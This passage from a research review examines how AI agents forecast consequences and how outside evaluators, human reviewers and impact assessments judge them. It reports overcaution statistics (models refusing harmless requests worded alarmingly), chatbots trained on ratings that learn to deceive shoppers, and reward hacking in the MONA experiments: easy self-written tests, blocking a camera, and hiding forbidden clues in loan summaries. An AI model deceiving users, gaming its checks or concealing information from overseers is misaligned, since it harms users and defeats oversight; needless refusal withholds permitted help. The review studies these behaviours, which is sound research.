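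Looking for reasons not to act may work better than looking for confirmation. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) describes a method in which an agent predicts the intended effect of an action and then lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong. The agent checks each objection against what it has already observed, or looks up more information without changing anything, and acts only if none of the objections holds up. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the method's success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than the best competing method's with extended reasoning, and 25.2 points higher without it. These figures measure completed tasks rather than avoided harm, but they suggest that a well-designed procedure can get agents to act on their predictions.

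### Judging outcomes or judging words

A world model built from a language model may also respond to alarming words instead of likely consequences. Wu, Quan and colleagues call this consequence-blindness in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025). For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill a Python process", which only means stopping a program.

Their benchmark contains 600 requests in 150 groups of four. Within each group, the wording is either alarming or neutral, and a full answer would be either dangerous or harmless. A model whose responses depended only on outcomes would answer the harmless requests and refuse the dangerous ones, regardless of wording.

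None of the 12 open models tested came close to both refusing the dangerous requests in neutral wording and answering the harmless ones in alarming wording. Gemma-3-12B answered 69% of the dangerous requests and refused 18% of the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B answered only 18% of the dangerous requests but refused 65% of the harmless ones. These error rates don't prove that wording was the cause, because a model that can't tell which outcomes are dangerous would also make both errors. Comparing a model's answers to dangerous requests in alarming and in neutral wording would be a more direct test.

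Training on examples of reasoning about consequences helped somewhat. The small model Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 19% of harmful requests on a separate benchmark, down from 41%, and answered 71% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, up from 66%. Training on ordinary safety examples produced rates of 22% and 68%, so much of the improvement came from safety training in general.

Newer models still miss hazards that the user doesn't mention. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests models that handle both text and images on requests with hidden dangerous consequences. Google's Gemini-3-Pro failed to recognise the hazard in 29.7% of cases. Other models improved greatly when their instructions included an explicit safety policy for each type of hazard, and the much smaller Gemma-3-12B then failed in only 2.9% of cases. The models evidently had much of the relevant information but did not use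 it until the instructions specified what to look for.

A model focused on its task can also overlook more important consequences. *MortalMATH* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, kept solving a maths problem while the user described a life-threatening emergency. Generating the solution could delay help by 10 to 15 seconds.

### The case for prediction and the tests it still needs

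Chen and colleagues argue that agents' worst failures often come from decisions that seem harmless at first but create hidden dependencies or irreversible changes. Checking only the present action can't reliably prevent such failures, so they recommend predicting consequences in addition to the ordinary checks. They also found that a small model could learn to make useful predictions from about 1,500 examples, which could make the method cheaper. Their argument for looking ahead is sound, but testing it requires tasks in which the delayed harm actually occurs. After the Python upgrade, for instance, the test would have to continue until another program failed. In the SafePred experiments, a language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules, which is only a proxy for whether anyone would have been harmed.

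Rare harms require many more tests. If an agent breaks no rules in 44 independent tasks, its true violation rate could still be as high as 6.6% (95% upper confidence limit). False alarms also matter more when harm is rare. If one run in 1,000 were dangerous, a guard that performed as well as DreamGuard did on SafetyDrift would raise nearly 40 false alarms for every dangerous run it caught, and people might start to ignore it.

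Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence that predictions themselves change decisions. Across three benchmarks, agents guarded by their model behaved unsafely in 7.2% of test cases on average. The rate rose to 12.3% when the researchers removed the written prediction but kept the same model as judge, and fell to 5.2% when they supplied a summary of what actually happened next. Better predictions therefore seem to lead to better verdicts. But the model had learned to judge with a prediction in its input, so removing the prediction may also have raised the unsafe rate by making the input unfamiliar.

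A stricter test would give the judge a realistic prediction from a different run, so that its input looked normal but contained no information about the proposed action. Researchers could also compare the guard with one that blocks the same share of actions at random. If agents were just as safe and completed as many tasks with either substitute, the predictions would have contributed nothing.

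## Experiments with outside evaluators, human and machine

A designer who doesn't trust an agent's forecasts can have an outside evaluator judge its actions. But if the final outcome is still unknown, the evaluator also has to rely on a forecast, which the agent may be able to influence. In 2025, two research teams proposed remedies that seem to contradict each other: one shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge, while the other excludes outcomes from the evaluation altogether.

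The disagreement is about two kinds of feedback. In foresight feedback, the evaluator judges an action from a forecast, before seeing any outcome. In hindsight feedback, the evaluator judges the action after seeing its outcome, real or simulated.

### Rating a shopping adviser before and after the purchase

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People usually give the ratings at the end of a conversation, before anyone knows whether the advice was good, so the ratings are foresight feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such feedback rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

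Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. If told the truth, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. If told falsely that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer is 90% sure that it does and buys it. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and so rates the false answer higher than the honest one.

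Suppose the rating instead depends on a world model that has not seen the conversation and gives this television a 20% chance of having 8K. The purchase is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the honest answer gets the higher rating. The world model's estimate is also wrong, because the true chance is zero, but the chatbot's answer cannot make it less accurate.

In general, let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $b(\cdot\mid z)$ the customer's beliefs about the world, and $\text{EU}(s,z)$ the customer's expected utility if the world is really in state $s$. The foresight value is

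$$\overrightarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[\text{EU}(s,z)].$$

The hindsight value replaces the customer's beliefs with those of a world model, $P$:

$$\overleftarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[\text{EU}(s,z)].$$

The second formula still contains $z$ because the customer's state of mind affects what the customer buys, but $z$ no longer affects the estimate of how the purchase turns out.

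Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer had one essential requirement and a choice of three items, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The team measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. A suitable item scored the lowest price among the suitable items divided by the price paid. For example, if the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

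Training one chatbot on immediate ratings raised average satisfaction to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. When customers learned whether their purchase met the requirement before they rated the service, training on their ratings produced satisfaction of only 0.41 but true utility of 0.18. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12.

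The team then had 200 people in the United States use chatbots trained in the two ways. Each person rated the service, learned whether any item they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the team counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
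| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor way to evaluate such a system. A company that collected only those ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

The experiment was favourable to hindsight, however, because the outcome was easy to simulate. The shop's records listed every feature, so the designers knew how each purchase would turn out. No such list exists for what a loan would do to a bakery. The horizon also has to be long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only $N$ steps past the decision is at most

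$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the reward at each step lies between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50.

Studies that follow people over time can also show whether a pleasant experience brings lasting benefits. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study of AI companions. People felt slightly better during conversations with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided a relationship. This advantage faded with repeated use, and participants' psychological health did not improve.

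Someone who judges a decision by its outcome also doesn't see what the alternatives would have led to. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer bought it and would have learned afterwards that the racks were adjustable. This gave the customer no reason to complain, because it didn't show that a cheaper model would also have met their needs. The team also tried giving customers the facts about every item, which is possible only when all the alternatives are known.

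### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry that a system that takes several steps could use an early one to corrupt a later evaluation. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is myopic because training rewards each action without counting any reward that later actions earn. An overseer provides the foresight by forecasting how useful each action will be.

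Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose, in state $s_i$, the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}[\text{later rewards}].$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval, $r^A$:

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The overseer may use intuition, a trained model or a lengthy research project to make the forecast, but may not look at what the action actually led to.

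In the main experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the program depended mostly on how many of the tests it passed. One of the programming problems was to determine whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. A model could write ten correct tests that all use such triangles, then submit a program that answers "true" to everything.

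Suppose a varied set of tests and an easy set both earn 0.1 for correctness, and the model's program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the easy ones. In ordinary training, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with the varied tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the easy ones, which favours easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing either set is only 0.1, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy. It learns separately to write programs that pass whatever tests it has.

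Farquhar and colleagues trained models ten times with each method and checked the programs with separate, high-quality tests. Ordinary training produced poor programs that scored high on the models' own tests, while MONA produced better programs that scored lower. Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement did not come from a better-informed judge. The team had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and this may have affected what it learned.

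The forecasts do not have to be perfect, since the method worked in the programming task even though the judge ignored coverage. The team varied forecast quality more systematically in a small grid world where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. As the team added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, fully myopic agents failed more often. Letting agents plan a few steps ahead restored performance, even with large errors, but agents that planned too far ahead blocked the camera. A designer would therefore have to find a planning horizon between these extremes.

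In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the team's published data from a neural-network version of this task. Agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Heath then replaced the exact forecasts with forecasts from small trained classifiers. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. This is weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe, because training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment and an agent that can hardly push a box has little chance to block the camera.

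MONA can fail when approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a loan task in which a model summarised each application and then decided from the summary alone. The model was not supposed to use one of the applicant's characteristics, although using it would have earned a higher reward. Ordinary training led the model to hide clues about the characteristic in the wording of its summaries. Training with MONA did not, as long as a separate language model judged the summaries. When the team instead based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden clues returned because they helped the copy earn a higher score.

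MONA has drawbacks even when it works. It cannot prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the ten tests and returns stored answers. It also discourages brilliant actions that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that baffled experts but turned out to be excellent. They thought the systems of the time probably didn't need the method, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

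### Two ways for a system to influence its evaluation

Farquhar and colleagues accept that the hindsight method addresses single-step problems, such as telling people what they want to hear, but they warn that it can encourage cheating over several steps. They would rather keep foresight feedback and use other methods against single-step cheating.

The two sets of results are compatible because the system could influence its evaluation in a different way in each experiment. In the shop, the chatbot could influence the customer's forecast but not the list of features used to check the purchase. In the programming task, the model wrote the tests that would later measure its success. Hindsight feedback removes the reward for changing the evaluator's beliefs, and MONA removes the reward for changing later events.

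Each method would probably fail on the other's task. If an overseer saw only the chatbot's answers, MONA would still reward a convincing lie about a television. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer. If the evaluator of the programming model saw only that all ten tests had passed, evaluating in hindsight would still reward easy tests. Neither team tried its method on the other's task, so these predictions rest only on how the methods work.

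Hindsight therefore suits cases where the system can't affect how the outcome is measured, and foresight those where the forecaster is hard to mislead. Lending may meet neither condition. If a bank rewards a chatbot that advises loan applicants for the share of borrowers who repay, the chatbot could raise that share by discouraging people who seem risky from applying. If the bank instead rewards it for how helpful applicants say the advice was, the chatbot could earn high ratings by promising them that they will be able to afford the repayments.

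Farquhar and colleagues also consider intermediate options, ranking ways of producing the overseer's approval by how much each depends on what the system achieves. They consider it safest for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. Forecasting how useful the action will be if the system continues is less restrictive and still quite safe. Playing out the rest of the task in a simulator is riskier, especially if the system itself acts in the simulation. Liang and colleagues' method resembles a safer version, in which a person acts in the simulation. Even then, a system could nudge that person into unknowingly completing a harmful plan.

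### People who review automated decisions

Both methods need an evaluator with good judgement, and lawmakers often assume that a person can provide it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of how well such oversight prevents discrimination.

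The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. They therefore knew how every "applicant" would perform as a worker or borrower, including those a reviewer later rejected. Real lenders and employers never have this information about the people they reject.

The team then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. Some of the professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The team warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

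Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared among those with the fair AI and became a preference for men among those with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

These shifts occurred even though nobody followed the AI closely. When it rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, so they were not selectively overriding bad advice. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. However, the team had trained both AIs on the same pool of applicants used in the experiment, which may have made them seem more accurate than they were.

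EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion but does not show that oversight is useless. The professionals ignored so much of the advice that their choices were probably less biased towards men than the discriminatory AI's would have been. A designer might still do better to remove the bias from the AI than to rely on reviewers to catch it.

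The team also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They complained that they rarely learned how decisions had turned out, so they couldn't judge their own performance or the AI's.

Reviewers may follow an AI more closely when they have little other basis for a decision. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions to control their bias, and participants' choices mirrored that bias. When candidates are equally good, following a biased suggestion does not produce a weaker shortlist, so no single choice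 looks wrong.

How well people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), university teaching assistants reviewed an AI's assessment of student work against a list of criteria. They could easily correct the AI when it wrongly marked a criterion as missing, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly marked one as satisfied. The paper therefore suggests making such an AI stricter. The same approach could help people who review an agent's actions, because they would check an action that was wrongly flagged but could overlook a dangerous one that wasn't flagged. However, reviewers would learn to dismiss the warnings if too many were false.

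### Machines that judge other machines' decisions

People cannot check every step of a system that makes thousands of decisions, so developers also use machines as judges. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine judge for agents that build machine-learning models automatically. These agents decide how to clean the data, which features to use and which type of model to train. Developers usually judge them by the accuracy of the final model. Du and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on these agents and found none that systematically measured the quality of the intermediate decisions.

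A bad decision can make the final accuracy look better. For example, if an agent lets information from the test data leak into training, the model can score well on the test but perform badly in use. Du and colleagues' evaluation agent reads the record of decisions without interfering. It rates each decision for appropriateness, consistency with earlier decisions, completeness, efficiency and risk, and flags those with poor ratings.

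The team planted 75 faults among 125 decisions. The evaluation agent caught 68, missed 7 and raised 5 false alarms. These results give an F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 68}{2\times 68+5+7}\approx 0.919.$$

This figure is weak evidence about language models as judges, because the tested version used fixed rules with added random noise to produce the ratings, not a language model. The average score over 500 repetitions was slightly lower, at 0.895. The team also chose known types of faults, so the test did not cover mistakes nobody had thought of.

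Faults were also unrealistically common, at 60% of decisions. If only 50 of 1,000 decisions were faulty and the evaluation agent performed as before, it would catch about 45 faults. It would also flag about 95 of the 950 sound decisions, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

Decisions in model building are easier to judge than loan decisions because an evaluator can go back and try the alternative, training a second model on the same data with a different choice at one step. Du and colleagues used this idea to compare 45 alternatives with the agent's original decisions. The estimated effects on final performance ranged from −4.9% to +8.3%, and changing the type of model had the largest effect. The team again simulated the performance figures, so the range illustrates the method and does not measure how much real agents' decisions matter.

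Another part of the study tested trained models under harder conditions. A model of California house prices explained 86% of the variation, but its typical error grew nearly fivefold when 30% of the input values were missing. An evaluator who looked only at the standard test would have missed this weakness.

Evaluators can also test an agent's actions where they do no damage. In an emulated tool environment, a language model imitates the email system, bank account or database that the agent would use. ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, combined such an emulator with a second language model that judged the record for harm. Developers can test dangerous situations this way without building or endangering real software. But the emulator is a world model, and the judge can assess only the consequences that the emulator generates. If the emulator leaves out another program's dependence on a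 deleted table, the deletion will look harmless.

Training a system in such an environment has a partial safety benefit. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a system trained in a simulator has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. However, it can still learn to exploit whatever the simulator includes, and the training doesn't teach it to avoid harms that the simulator omits.

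### What makes an evaluator independent

A second opinion adds little if it comes from the same evidence. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which proposes training forecasters on events that have since happened, argues that a language-model judge can pass on its own biases if it only rereads what the forecaster saw, whereas knowing how events turned out adds new evidence. For a refused loan, a debt adviser's knowledge would add more than a second reading of the application. When the outcome is not yet available, an evaluator can at least look for information that the system did not supply, such as the shop's own list of features.

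An evaluator should also make different mistakes from the system. Suppose the system fails to recognise 10% of harmful actions, and so does its evaluator. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1% of harmful actions. In general, if each misses a share $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, it rises to 5.5%, so more than half of the harmful actions that the system misses also get past the evaluator. For this reason, Du and colleagues planned to use another company's model as the judge, but their rule-based test could not show whether this helped. As Zhao and colleagues found with predictive checks, using a different model is not enough by itself.

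Human reviewers can share errors too. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality. A panel from one country would probably have repeated that bias, while a mixed panel might have offset some of it.

Finally, evaluators need a reason to be accurate but no reason to prefer a particular answer. Boeken and colleagues' doctor example showed that even rewarding accuracy can lead a forecaster to recommend the worse treatment. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with paying outsiders to forecast how well a system will do. In their loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden clues in a summary and correctly predict a high score. They would profit without having to tell the overseer about the clues, and the overseer would then reward the system for hiding them. A lender that paid reviewers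 to predict repayment would likewise give them no reason to find out how a refusal affected the baker.

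## Impact assessments and expert forecasts written before deployment

Governments can require organisations to consider consequences that nobody pays them to predict. They usually do this through an impact assessment, a document that an organisation writes before a system goes into use. It describes whom the system will affect, what could go wrong and what the organisation will do about it. It is a forecast about a whole system rather than a single action.

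### From answers to duties in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. Each answer earns points, which place the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines the department's duties.

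Suppose a department with a backlog of disability benefit claims plans to let a model approve or refuse the clear cases and send the rest to an officer. A wrong refusal could leave someone unable to pay the rent for months. The table shows invented scores for this department alongside the real maximum scores.

| Area | Examples of topics | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served | 22 | 14 |
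| System | Who built it and who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether its results can be explained | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | Kind of decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 52 | 30 |
| Data | Personal information, bias, accuracy | 55 | 28 |
| Total | | 169 | 95 |

A risk score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, "high impact" (51% to 75%). But a department that earns at least 62 of the 77 points for safeguards (80%) may deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction lowers the score to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and moves the system to Level II, "moderate impact".

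That one point could decide whether a person has to review each refusal. Before the June 2025 amendments, the directive allowed a Level II system to make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III, a human had to make the final decision, staff had to complete training courses, and the department's most senior official had to approve the system. Both levels required notice to applicants and a review by at least one qualified expert. The amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

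A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets little credit for a safeguard it is unsure about. But for questions about risks, it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one. Suppose the department had no idea how long a wrong refusal would affect people or whether the damage could be undone, and so scored 12 points fewer. Its total would be 83, or 49%, and the system would fall to Level II even without the deduction. The department would then have fewer duties because it knew less about the consequences.

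Designers may later learn some of the outcomes they could not foresee. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development. Departments complete its impact assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The score works better as a rule for deciding how much care a system needs than as a forecast of harm, and the rule could be useful even if officials are poor forecasters. The score is not a probability of harm, and questions about impact contribute at most 52 of its 169 points, slightly fewer than questions about data.

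Some answers contain forecasts, but not all of these can be checked. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that prioritises a backlog of employment-insurance recalculations. When asked what benefits they expected, including any performance targets, officials wrote that the model would reduce the backlog, ease officers' workload and improve service, but they gave no figure or date for any of these.

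### What counts as foreseeable in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" uses, which include screening claims for public benefits and scoring individuals' creditworthiness. Article 9 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use a system as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and any further risks they find through monitoring after launch.

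This standard doesn't require a provider to predict everything, but it does expect the provider to foresee what it reasonably could, and failing to look is no excuse. In the benefits system, a provider could hardly claim surprise if the model wrongly refused people with rare conditions that were almost absent from its data. It is less clear whether the provider should have foreseen that advisers would coach applicants to use phrases that make the model more likely to approve them.

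Outcomes can also become foreseeable as people learn about misuse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers must take account of known ways of getting around those safeguards. A method that one user publishes could therefore become one that every provider should anticipate.

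Article 27 also requires certain deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and lenders and insurers that assess individuals. The deployer must describe how the system will be used, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur.

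*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the article covers rights only indirectly, because it focuses on risks of harm. An applicant who gets the correct amount of money but no explanation of the decision may have lost a right without suffering an obvious harm. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the article also does not require an assessment of every cloud contract or partnership between AI companies, even though these may affect many people's rights.

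Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date.

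In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), five professionals described doing a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only two named the method they used. Another interviewee worried about "invading some other team's scope", because fundamental rights overlap with several areas of law. Interviewees were particularly concerned about how to measure risks to rights at all.

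### What people write when asked to predict harm

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. This was an early large-scale attempt to have researchers forecast consequences in writing. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements in the accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable", which the rules allowed for theoretical work.

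Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, since a sentence denying any negative effects also contains the word "negative", but researchers who want a paper accepted have a reason to play down its dangers. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) examined a sample of 300 statements more closely, including how specific and certain the authors were. Neither team tested whether the predicted consequences occurred.

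In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its requirement for broader impact statements with a checklist. Ashurst and her co-authors found some thoughtful statements and think one year with little guidance is too short a trial to judge the idea. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the checklist made matters worse because readers of the papers never see it and researchers come to regard ethics as bureaucracy.

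Companies have similar problems. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and talking to staff at a technology organisation that had templates for assessing risks. Most data scientists ignored the templates. One said she would use them only if she had to, and one team filled them in to show clients that it had complied, after the work was finished and too late to influence the design. The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers weren't allowed to record the meetings.

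Developers who publish models online often write even less. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 "model cards", the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). Only 64,116 had a section related to risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no substantive information, usually because the developer had left the default template unchanged.

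### Comparing forecasts with recorded incidents

Rao and her co-authors also compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with harms later reported in the news. An existing repository contained 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, sorted by hand into seven categories. The team used a language model to sort 37,401 mentions of risk from model cards and 869 recorded incidents into the same categories. The table shows five of the seven categories.

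| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The other two categories (bias and toxic content, and technical failure) made up 81% of developers' mentions but 51% of incidents. Developers seem to focus on what a model may do wrong by itself and neglect what people may do with it. Rao and colleagues suggest that human behaviour is harder to predict.

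These percentages don't measure whether the forecasts were correct. Researchers may be right to emphasise slow social harms, which journalists are less likely to report as incidents. A developer who writes one line about fraud and ten about bias may have foreseen both. The comparison also uses categories of risk, rather than checking a forecast for a particular system against what that system later did.

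*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matches incidents to earlier filings by the same companies. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important and can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers used language models to classify incidents and filings by 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

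In 45% of cases, a company involved had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand. In another 5%, a company disclosed it only afterwards, and in the remaining 50%, no company involved disclosed it. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before its chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. It had disclosed no risk of the type involved when changes to its search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80% that month.

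Companies had previously disclosed the relevant risk for 62% of system failures, but for only 1% of harms to society such as disinformation and concentration of power. Company size or a general habit of disclosing risks doesn't explain a gap this large, because the rates were 54% and 29% when the team randomly shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents in the same year.

Even the 45% overstates foresight, because a general warning about a company's AI can count as a match. The study also doesn't count false alarms, so a company that listed all 24 types of risk every year would match every incident without having predicted anything in particular. The share of incidents with no match before or after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this may only be because companies listed more risks. Companies rarely learned from their own incidents. When a company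 had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident, it did so afterwards in only 9% of cases.

A company's managers may have foreseen a harm that they did not disclose. Investors may not care about a harm that costs the company nothing, in which case managers had no duty to mention it. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore argue that companies should also disclose risks to the people they affect, or that regulators should make such harms expensive enough to matter to investors. Securities filings are a poor substitute in this respect for impact assessments, which are already supposed to cover those people.

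Harms can also go unnoticed when they fall outside the categories that forecasters use. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security weaknesses in language-model applications with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the classified incidents, 2,394 in all, were outside the ranking's scope, including mistaken facial recognition and discriminatory hiring tools. The ranking was never meant to cover these harms, so an organisation that used only this list would have missed them.

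### Using language models to list more harms

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) attributes many missed harms to practitioners' limited imagination. It also cites David Collingridge's principle that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life. If Collingridge is right, better imagination will help only up to a point. Language models can still suggest possibilities that a team hasn't considered.

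AHA!, a tool from 2023, used the language model GPT-3 to write short stories about how a system's failures might affect different people. Farsight, a tool from 2024, found news reports of incidents related to the application a developer was building, and helped the developer explore its possible uses, the people it might affect and the harms it might cause.

Nahar and her co-authors wanted to reach people who weren't already interested in the subject, so they had language models write concrete, severe and surprising stories about a team's own product. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee is trapped for hours. The researchers compared these stories with more ordinary ones in a study of 29 practitioners. People who saw the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying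 harms and added five times as many new categories of harm.

These practitioners clearly thought harder, but the study didn't test whether the harms they listed were likely. Stories selected for being severe and surprising may draw attention to unusual disasters and away from common problems. A long list can still help, because a designer can't prepare for a harm that nobody has mentioned. But deciding which harms deserve time and money requires some idea of how likely each one is.

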